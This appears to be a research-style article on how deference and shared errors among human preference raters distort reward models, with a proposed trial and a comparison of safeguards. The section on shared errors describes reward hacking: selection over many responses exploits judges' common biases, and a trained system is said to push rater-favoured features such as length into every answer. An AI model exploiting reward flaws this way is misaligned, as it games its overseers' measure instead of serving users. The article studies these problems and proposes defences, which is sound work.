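Copying at random is a crude model of how people use each other's labels. Economists have studied what happens when people use each other's choices sensibly. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants. Before anyone gets a tip, restaurant A is slightly more likely to be better. Each person then gets a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Suppose 99 tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels out their own tip for B, so they choose A because of its slight initial advantage. Everyone else reasons the same way, and all 100 end up at A, even though it is almost certainly worse.

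Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this pattern an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*. In a cascade, each person does best to follow those who went before, regardless of their own information.

Raters can start a cascade in the same way. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev label an item in that order, each can see all earlier labels, and each has a private view that is right 70% of the time. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own view. Ana chooses A. If Ben thinks B is right, the evidence is balanced and he chooses B. But if Ben also chooses A, Chloe should choose A even if she thinks B is right, because two views outweigh one. Dev knows that Chloe would have chosen A in any case, so he learns nothing from her label. He should therefore choose A whatever his own view is, and so should everyone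 after him.

A lead of two labels therefore stops the group from learning. Ana and Ben are both right on 49% of items and both wrong on 9%. They disagree on the other 42%, so Chloe starts afresh. Correct and incorrect cascades thus form in the ratio 49 to 9, and the group's accuracy can't rise above 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5%. On average, only about 3.4 raters contribute their own view before a cascade begins.

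| Number of raters | Majority right if all labels are blind | Majority right if each rater sees earlier labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 83.4% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 84.5% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 84.5% |

With five raters, the loss from visible labels is less than two percentage points, so sensible use of earlier labels does little harm in a programme that collects three to five labels per item. The loss becomes large when a programme collects many labels per item to get close to certainty. Agreement is again misleading, because all five raters give the same label on 58% of items and are wrong on 15.5% of those.

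The limit also depends on what raters do when the evidence is balanced. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for people who then toss a coin. For raters who are right 70% of the time, the limit is 75.3%. If Ben privately favours B but chooses A on a coin toss, Chloe will still count his label as some support for A.

Visible expertise can make the result worse. Suppose everyone knows that Ana is right 71% of the time and the others 70%. Ben and everyone else should then follow her whenever they disagree with her. The group's accuracy stays at 71%, whereas it could have reached 84.5% if Ana had been no better than her colleagues. Bikhchandani and colleagues, in their survey, cite the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, as an institution that avoided this problem by having its judges vote in reverse order of seniority.

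Several things can prevent or break a cascade. If raters see the evidence behind earlier labels, not just the labels, each new person adds information, which is one reason discussion between raters can help. A cascade also rests on a lead of only two views, so one new fact can overturn it. Raters can express doubts on a fine rating scale that they can't express in a choice between A and B. People who overrate their own judgment also help, because they keep revealing it to those who follow. The medical faculty's reluctance to change their scores may have made each score less accurate, but it gave the organisers more independent information.

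Banerjee points out that people who didn't yet know their place in the order might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. In a rating programme, this would mean collecting several blind labels before showing any to other raters.

These models apply to factual questions and to raters who are guessing what the programme wants, but less to questions of personal taste.

### How the score gap changes

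The same percentages can also reflect differences in taste. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A, which explains why hot water shrinks wool, and 30% prefer the shorter response B. If everyone reports their own preference, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward 0.85 higher than B's.

| What the programme records | Share for A | Score gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater's own preference | 70% | 0.85 |
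| Five labels, with four raters copying the first half the time | 70% on average | 0.85 |
| Only the majority of five independent raters | 84% | 1.64 |
| Labels from juniors who defer half the time to a senior who always prefers B | 35% | −0.62 |
| Only the majority of five such juniors | 24% | −1.18 |

Copying a typical rater mainly loses information. The first rater prefers A in some comparisons and B in others, so over many similar comparisons the copied labels still divide 70/30. The reward model learns roughly the right gap between A and B, but from less evidence. With an average correlation of 0.35, 1,000 labels from panels of five carry as much information as about 417 independent ones, and the margin of error around the 70% is roughly 50% wider. The programme could make up for this by buying 2.4 times as many labels.

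This holds only if different people go first. If one confident rater always goes first and the others copy, that person's habits, such as a fondness for bullet points, will appear in most of the labels and no longer cancel out.

Recording only the consensus distorts the gap even when every rater is independent. If 70% of people prefer A and 30% don't, 84% of groups of five drawn from them will have a majority for A. The reward model therefore learns from an 84/16 split, and the gap grows from 0.85 to ln(0.837/0.163) = 1.64. Larger panels exaggerate the gap more, and a majority vote among nine raters would raise it to 2.21.

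If the question is factual and A is correct, the exaggeration does no harm, because 84% is closer to the truth than 70%. If it is a matter of taste, the reward model learns that A is much more popular than it is. The gap also grows for other splits, from 0.41 to 0.77 for a 60/40 preference and from 2.20 to 4.75 for a 90/10 preference. A developer could compensate later in training if every gap roughly doubled, but a programme that holds consensus meetings for only some tasks will produce gaps that are not comparable. A 70/30 preference from the meetings will look as strong as an 84/16 preference from individual labels.

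Deference to one senior person can reverse which response the reward model prefers. Suppose a team leader always prefers B, and the juniors know it. If each junior goes along with the leader on half of the comparisons and answers honestly on the rest, A receives 0.5 × 70% = 35% of their labels. The gap becomes ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62, so the reward model scores B higher even though most of the juniors prefer A. Hiring more juniors won't help if they defer as often, and a majority vote makes the error larger.

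Juniors can reverse the result by deferring less than half the time, and the closer their own preferences are to an even split, the less deference it takes. If a share p of them prefers A, the result reverses once they defer on more than 1 − 1/(2p) of comparisons. That threshold is 44% for a 90/10 preference, 29% for 70/30 and 17% for 60/40.

### Why training exploits shared errors

A shift in the labels can become much larger in the AI system's behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard result for the ideal outcome of training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If a bias changes the score gap between two responses by Δr, it multiplies the odds of the system writing one and not the other by

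exp(Δr / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters would have divided evenly between two kinds of response, but a fifth of the labels come from raters whose circumstances make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the warmer one. The overall split moves to 53/47 and the score gap to 0.12. With a λ of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of exp(1.2), or 3.3. A system that wrote the two kinds equally often would now write the warmer one 77% of the time. A shift of three points in the labels has become a shift of 27 points in the output.

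When raters share an error, they favour a feature that the reward model can recognise, such as length or a confident tone, and the AI system can put more of it into every answer. Careless clicks don't usually have this effect, because they shrink the gaps between scores without changing which answer scores highest.

Random errors also do harm. When Wu reversed labels at random, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no reversals to 0.39 with half of the labels reversed. At that point the labels contained no information about quality, and choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 responses was no better than choosing at random, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores from the model trained on the reversed labels kept rising as the number of responses to choose from increased.

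Afrin and Shihab (2026) analyse this kind of selection for panels of AI judges and reward models in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They treat each judge's score as the response's true quality plus an error. When a system generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, it tends to pick a good response that also has a favourable error. Averaging the scores removes errors that differ between judges but leaves errors the judges share.

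In one version of their model, quality and each judge's error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the system keeps the best-scoring of 32 responses, that response's score exceeds its true quality by the following amount on average.

| Number of judges | Independent errors | Average correlation of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

Hiring 500 judges nearly eliminates the problem if their errors are independent, but removes less than a quarter of it if the errors are correlated. Searching over more responses makes the problem worse. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on the expected overstatement that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses, so the limit is about 2.2 times as high for 32 responses as for two.

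They also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge adds one point to long responses, the scores are the same as if long responses really were one point better. Disagreement between judges doesn't help, because it reflects only the errors they don't share. The same reasoning applies to human raters who all know what their team leader likes. To detect the error, a developer needs other evidence, such as a checkable fact.

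### Why combining labels can produce false confidence

Many methods of combining labels treat each label as independent evidence. If five independent raters, each right 70% of the time, all choose A, the odds that A is correct are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%. But if four of them copy the first rater half the time, a unanimous label is right only 87.2% of the time. A method that assumes independence would still give 98.6%, because it counts the first rater's opinion more than once.

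Dawid and Skene's well-known 1979 method also estimates how reliable each rater is. It infers the correct labels, gives more weight to raters who match them, and repeats with the new weights. Suppose the five raters are each right 70% of the time, but two of them always copy the first and the other two work independently. The three matching labels win every vote, so those raters appear to be always right. The independent raters agree with them on only 58% of items and appear barely better than chance. The method therefore gives the most weight to three labels that together carry no more information than one.

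Li, Rubinstein and Cohn argued in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2019) that existing methods did not adequately model correlations between workers. Their model divides the items that share a correct label into hidden subgroups and lets each worker's reliability vary between them. Workers who are misled by the same subgroup, such as huskies with broad faces, therefore make correlated errors in the model. Across 17 datasets, the model had the highest average accuracy of ten methods.

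That was an important improvement for questions with a correct answer, but later results suggest that better formulas can recover only some of the accuracy lost to correlation. For Kohli's nine AI judges, Dawid and Skene's method was slightly less accurate than a simple majority vote on one dataset (70.7% compared with 72.0%). The best stable method on any dataset closed only about a tenth of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

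Afrin and Shihab compared several ways of combining five AI judges that picked from 32 attempts at each maths problem. Panels of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge, but no weighting scheme clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so small differences would have been hard to find.

More checking can even increase confidence in a wrong label. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, consider a programme that asks one reviewer after another whether an existing label is correct. Suppose reviewers approve correct labels 70% of the time and normally approve wrong ones 30% of the time. But on one comparison, the label favours a longer but worse response, and reviewers approve it 70% of the time because they share a preference for length. Twenty reviews should produce about 14 approvals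 and six rejections. If the programme treats these as independent evidence, it will calculate the odds that the label is correct as (0.7/0.3)⁸, or nearly 900 to 1. Yang and colleagues prove that, with enough reviews, the calculated probability that the wrong label is correct approaches 1 whenever the bias is stronger than the reviewers' ability to recognise a correct label.

A programme that allows for shared bias will give the label a lower probability of being correct. Suppose it starts with a 70% probability that the label is correct and a 20% probability that reviewers share a bias in its favour. The reviews are equally consistent with a correct label and no bias, or a wrong label and a shared bias. However many reviews come in, the probability that the label is correct settles near (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 90%. Changing that figure requires a different kind of evidence.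 A new label from someone who judges the responses from scratch may help, but only if the bias affects that person differently.

### What researchers have measured and what they have assumed

The 2026 studies of shared or systematic error use very different kinds of evidence, and few of them involve human preference raters.

| Study | Evidence from people | Evidence from AI models | Simulated or assumed |
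|---|---|---|---|
| Ghafouri and colleagues | Existing ratings of AI responses and harmful prompts | None | Removal of inconsistent raters |
| Wu | 50 raters whose choices were secretly swapped | AI judges and trained reward models | Reversed labels in the training data |
| Kohli | 100 labels per item, mainly as an answer key | Nine AI judges | How independent judges would vote |
| Afrin and Shihab | None | AI judges scoring generated answers | Errors that follow a bell curve |
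| Yang and colleagues | Some existing annotations | AI judges checking facts | Most tests of shared bias |
| Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk | None of their own | None | The size of the bias and the correlation |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful work changes what raters reward. A rater who has spent weeks reading about abuse or self-harm may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. Colleagues with the same workload might develop a similar preference without seeing each other's labels, so peer anonymity would not prevent it.

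Psychological strain may change raters' preference labels, but nobody has shown that it does. Most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. One proposed test is whether a rater's liking for comforting responses grows with exposure to distressing material. Only companies that keep records for each rater could run it.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable preferences in real ratings. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, they found 44 cases in which one person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded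 version.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, whereas errors from mere carelessness might have cancelled out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Part of this pattern may come from how Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency. A rater who gives almost everything a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high scores and consistency will tend to go together. The result shows that removing inconsistent raters can change how harmful the content is rated, as well as how noisy the labels are, but it doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. They did not test whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, produces a better reward model.

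## Testing for deference in a rating programme and limiting it

A company that employs preference raters could randomly vary what they see to measure how much they defer to each other. The trial proposed below would take about four hours of each rater's time and would help the company decide which safeguards are worth paying for.

### A trial with four conditions

The company would give each rater a batch of 50 comparisons and randomly assign the batch to one of four conditions. The batches in all four conditions would come from the same set of comparisons.

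| Condition | What the rater sees beside the two responses |
|---|---|
| No label | Nothing |
| Label without a source | "Another rater chose B" |
| Senior rater's label | "A senior rater chose B" |
| New rater's label | "A new rater chose B" |

Comparing raters who see no label with those who see one without a source measures the effect of seeing any label. Comparing raters who are told the label came from a senior rater with those told it came from a new rater measures the effect of rank, since both groups see a label and its source.

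The software would choose the displayed label at random, favouring A half the time and B half the time. If it displayed real labels, a rater might match a senior colleague because both had recognised the better response. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of AI judges, the judges' outcomes under the baseline method always followed true labels but barely moved towards false ones. If researchers had used only true labels, they might have mistaken correct answers for copying.

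The software would also draw a label for raters who see none, but keep it hidden. By chance, these raters should disagree with the hidden label half the time, which gives a baseline for comparing the other groups.

Attributing a random label to a senior rater deceives the raters who see it, as the invented scores did in the experiment on medical faculty. The company should keep these comparisons out of training and ignore them when it sets pay or quality scores. It should also tell raters about the deception once everyone has finished, although some may then distrust the labels they see in later work.

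The programme could avoid deceiving raters by first collecting real labels from two senior and two new raters. Where the two senior raters disagreed with each other and the two new raters did too, it could truthfully attribute either answer to either rank, so it could still choose the answer and rank at random. But these would mostly be close comparisons, so the programme would learn little from the trial about deference on easy ones.

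Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, used a similar design to test the layout of a labelling task. They randomly assigned each of 917 people to one of five versions of the task, which differed only in how they arranged the questions. Each person checked up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the versions.

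### What to measure

The main outcome is how far raters' choices move towards the displayed label. If raters adopt the label on a share d of comparisons and otherwise ignore it, they will disagree with it on (1 − d)/2 of all comparisons. Disagreement of 45% would therefore mean that they had adopted the label on about 10% of comparisons.

Accuracy on comparisons with known answers shows whether this movement does harm. Raters who are normally right 70% of the time would drop to 66% if they adopted a random label on a fifth of comparisons. But a surprising label might prompt them to recheck a claim, which would make them more accurate.

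The known answers should be facts, such as the correct dose of a drug. For *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, would-be raters had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 questions. That tests whether they share the artists' taste. Someone who agreed with the artists 80% of the time on average would fail the test 37% of the time.

The company would also train one reward model per condition and test how well each predicts the choices of a separate panel of raters who work blind. This requires further comparisons that show raters their colleagues' real labels, because random labels push raters towards A and B equally often and so could not reproduce the effect of a senior rater's consistent taste. The visibility rules would stay the same, so raters in the senior condition would see real labels from senior raters.

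The company should score the reward models on their predicted probabilities, using the penalty from training, as well as on which response they rank higher. If 70% of the panel prefers A, a model that gives A a 70% chance has an average penalty of 0.61, and one that gives it 84% has a penalty of 0.67. An accuracy score would not separate them, because both rank A higher.

Differences between the models may be small. When Kern and colleagues trained a model on each version's labels, average accuracy at recognising offensive language varied only from 77% to 80%. They had 6,750 training labels per version, and predicting preferences is probably harder, so this part of the trial may need many more comparisons than the rest. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a simple grid game, in which teaching people to judge by a particular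 measure changed both their preferences and the reward functions learned from them.

Agreement between raters would be a poor measure of deference, because copying can raise or lower it. Suppose two raters, each right 70% of the time, see the same random label. They agree on 58% of comparisons if they ignore the label, 57% if each adopts it a fifth of the time, and nearly 65% if each adopts it half the time. Each rater's accuracy falls to 66% when they adopt the label a fifth of the time and to 60% when they adopt it half the time.

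*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) shows why an independent check matters. Trained students corrected grammatical analyses of 360 sentences without knowing whether a person or a computer program had produced them. One program scored 82% against the corrected human analyses, but 89% against the corrected version of its own output. Where the two corrected versions differed, students who didn't know their sources preferred the human-based one 62% to 64% of the time. The program's higher score therefore came partly from mistakes that the students had failed to correct.

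### How many comparisons the trial needs

The trial should be able to detect a difference as large as the one between blinded and unblinded second readers in English breast screening (38.6% and 33.0% disagreement), for example between labels attributed to new and senior raters. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of comparisons in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

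With p₁ = 0.386 and p₂ = 0.330, this gives about 1,150. Detecting an equally large drop from the 50% baseline takes about 1,240.

The formula assumes labels are independent, but a rater who follows colleagues once will probably do so again. The correction that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to groups of raters also works for several labels from one rater. It multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's labels. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98. Each condition then needs about 2,300 comparisons from 46 raters, or 9,200 comparisons and 184 raters in total.

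The correlation of 0.02 is a guess, and a small pilot would give a better estimate. If it were 0.05, each condition would need about 4,000 comparisons. Using more raters, with fewer comparisons each, reduces the total. With 20 comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.02, 80 raters and 1,600 comparisons per condition would be enough.

The required sample depends even more on the size of the effect. If raters deferred as often as people did to the AI model in the news experiment (29%), about 180 comparisons per condition would be enough to detect it, or 360 after the correction. An effect half as large as the one in breast screening would require about four times the original sample.

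Raters for the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At those rates and five minutes per comparison, 9,200 comparisons would cost between $21,000 and $69,000, excluding the reward models and the blind panel. By comparison, Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for preference data as a smaller one.

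### Signs of deference in existing records

A company that doesn't want to run a trial can look for signs of deference in its own records, if they include each rater's rank and the time of every label and revision.

One sign of deference is that junior raters change their labels more often than senior ones after seeing that they disagree. Raters would change some labels even without seeing a disagreement. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, two annotators each labelled 80 items again as hidden repeats and changed 24% and 16% of their labels. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest adding small sets of repeated items to preference projects, which would give a company its own baseline for how often labels change.

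Juniors may also change their labels more often because they make more mistakes. In *Argumentation in Waltz's "Emerging Structure of International Politics"* (2024), two political scientists disagreed about how parts of a text supported each other. Many of the disagreements arose because one of them had missed a link. They mostly settled these in favour of the one who had used the labelling scheme for longer, which could reflect expertise or deference.

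Comparisons with known answers help to distinguish deference from justified agreement. Suppose a junior and a senior rater disagree on 100 factual comparisons, and the junior is right on 40. If the pair settles on the junior's answer in only 20 cases, it has discarded at least 20 correct answers.

The company needs each rater's own revisions for this check, because final labels can favour one rater even when nobody defers. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examines a multilingual benchmark with two annotators per item. When they disagreed and nobody reviewed the item, the system kept the first annotator's label 98.7% of the time. When a third person reviewed the disagreement, the final label matched each annotator's about equally often.

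Another check is whether agreement depends on who labels first. Suppose a junior and a senior rater agree on 75% of comparisons when the senior goes first and on 65% when the junior does. If the software assigned the order at random, the gap suggests that the junior follows the senior more than the senior follows the junior. If seniors go second mainly on difficult items, the gap may only reflect the difficulty. If raters are not supposed to see each other's labels, a gap could mean that they are sharing answers in a chat room.

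A company should also suspect deference if agreement among raters rises for several weeks but accuracy on known answers does not, because clearer guidelines would normally improve both. For questions of taste, the company can ask new raters to label a sample blind every month and check whether the regular team's choices drift away from theirs.

Records of how raters read may help explain why one of them changed a label. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that preference raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread parts of the text, while those who went back and forth between the two responses disagreed more often. A rater who switches to a senior's label without looking at either response again has probably not found a new reason to change it. But recording every rater's reading would add to the surveillance that may make some of them defer.

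Outsiders can rarely make these checks. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* includes up to three individual scores and written reasons per comparison, but its published examples do not identify the raters or give their rank. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges developers to release individual preferences and notes that an update to HelpSteer2 did so.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves | Main cost |
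|---|---|---|---|
| Blind first labels, kept alongside revisions | Copying before raters form a view | Guessing what seniors want | More labels |
| Pseudonyms | Deference to particular people | Following the majority | Raters can't recognise real expertise |
| Reasons before identities | Deference to rank in a discussion | Persuasive but wrong arguments | Time to write and read |
| Juniors speak first | Repeating what a senior has just said | Anticipating what the senior will say | A moderator, and more exposure for juniors |
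| Adjudication that preserves dissent | Loss of minority views | Deference before adjudication | More complicated data |

**Blind first labels.** For *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), three lexicographers reviewed labels for the meanings of words. They could not see each other's answers or the existing label, and at least two of them had to agree on a new label. They corrected the labels on 211 of the 307 items they kept. The rule also removed items on which all three disagreed, and removing such items would not suit a preference dataset.

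Hiding an existing label can expose errors that a reviewer might otherwise approve. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of when AI systems should use a person's stated preferences, two annotators worked without seeing the original labels. For 16 revised pairs, both chose the opposite of the original label.

Raters can discuss the instructions and still label items blind. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), ten annotators first labelled about 50 items from each dataset, and the researchers used their disagreements to clarify the guidelines. Five of the ten then labelled each remaining item without seeing the others' answers.

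When raters go on to see another opinion, it is important to keep their blind labels separate from later revisions. *RITE* (2026), a test of AI agents, had six people judge whether agents had completed their tasks, with three people per case. The software locked their answers before showing them an automatic judge's verdicts and reasons. The majority's blind answer matched the judge's verdict in 76% of cases. After raters saw the verdicts and reasons, 84% of individual responses agreed with the judge. The two figures measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. The researchers relied mainly on the blind answers because the judge's reasons may have influenced the later ones.

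The main expense is additional labels. At the pay rates and speed assumed for the trial, one more blind label for each of 40,000 comparisons would cost between $93,000 and $300,000. Blind labels may also show embarrassingly low agreement. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight annotators who could not see an automatic judge's verdicts reached a kappa of only 0.135. The results were very different from those of an earlier study in which annotators had reconciled their labels, though the brief instructions may have contributed to the difference.

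Some software supports blinding. Encord's *Consensus Workflows* hides annotators' labels from each other and lets a reviewer compare them afterwards. Rayyan's *Understanding Blinding Labels Reasons and Ratings in Collaborative Reviews*, written for teams that screen research papers, recommends turning blinding off once everyone has finished, to resolve conflicts. Label Studio warns that its free version can organise work into separate tabs but does not completely isolate annotators.

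HumanSignal's *Redact Annotator PII* explains how to hide names, pictures and dates from annotators and reviewers, but not from administrators. It warns that this information stays visible elsewhere in the software unless the company restricts access there too. For *OMIBench* (2026), senior reviewers checked a random 5% of items each week without knowing who had labelled them, which should stop a rater's reputation from affecting the check.

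A permanent pseudonym can acquire a reputation of its own if raters learn that "Rater 17" is usually right. Assigning a new pseudonym for each comparison prevents this, but makes it harder for raters to learn whose advice to trust.

A programme could limit deference by having raters read a colleague's argument and decide whether to change their own label before they learn who the colleague is. Some programmes already collect suitable written reasons. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues asked raters to justify each preference in 10 to 50 words. The protocol in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) requires experts to quote the evidence for each label, and if two experts disagree, a third sees both sets of reasons.

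Reasons can also narrow people's attention. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), people who labelled sponsored posts on social media agreed more when they saw explanations written by ChatGPT. The researchers warned that the explanations might have led the labellers to rely on the features ChatGPT mentioned.

**Having juniors speak first** adds little work to a meeting that would happen anyway, but its benefits for preference rating are untested, and the ICML trial of speaking order hid reviewers' names. Speaking first can be uncomfortable for a junior who expects the team leader to disagree, and a leader who has the final say can still overrule everyone.

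Delphi panels don't have to reach a consensus, but many labelling projects need one answer per item. These projects can still preserve dissent by keeping the original labels. For *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a dataset of arguments in several languages, annotators settled most labels by majority vote, and an adjudicator decided only the 107 ties. The researchers released every original label as well as the final ones. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) describes a similar precaution, in which adjudicators record their decisions separately and leave the original labels unchanged.

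Other projects give senior people more control. In the first two stages of *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements live, and a senior researcher settled any they could not resolve. A programme that uses such an adjudicator can at least check whether the result depends on who adjudicates. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in chatbots' medical answers, for example, two adjudicators judged some of the same items.

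Keeping minority labels doesn't guarantee a better model. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared models trained on a single majority label with models trained on the split between annotators, using possibly sexist comments. Overall performance was about the same. Some models trained on the split matched annotators better on disputed comments but worse on unanimous ones, and they treated more comments as disputed than the annotators had. A company would therefore need to decide which kinds of comparison matter most before changing how it trains a reward model.
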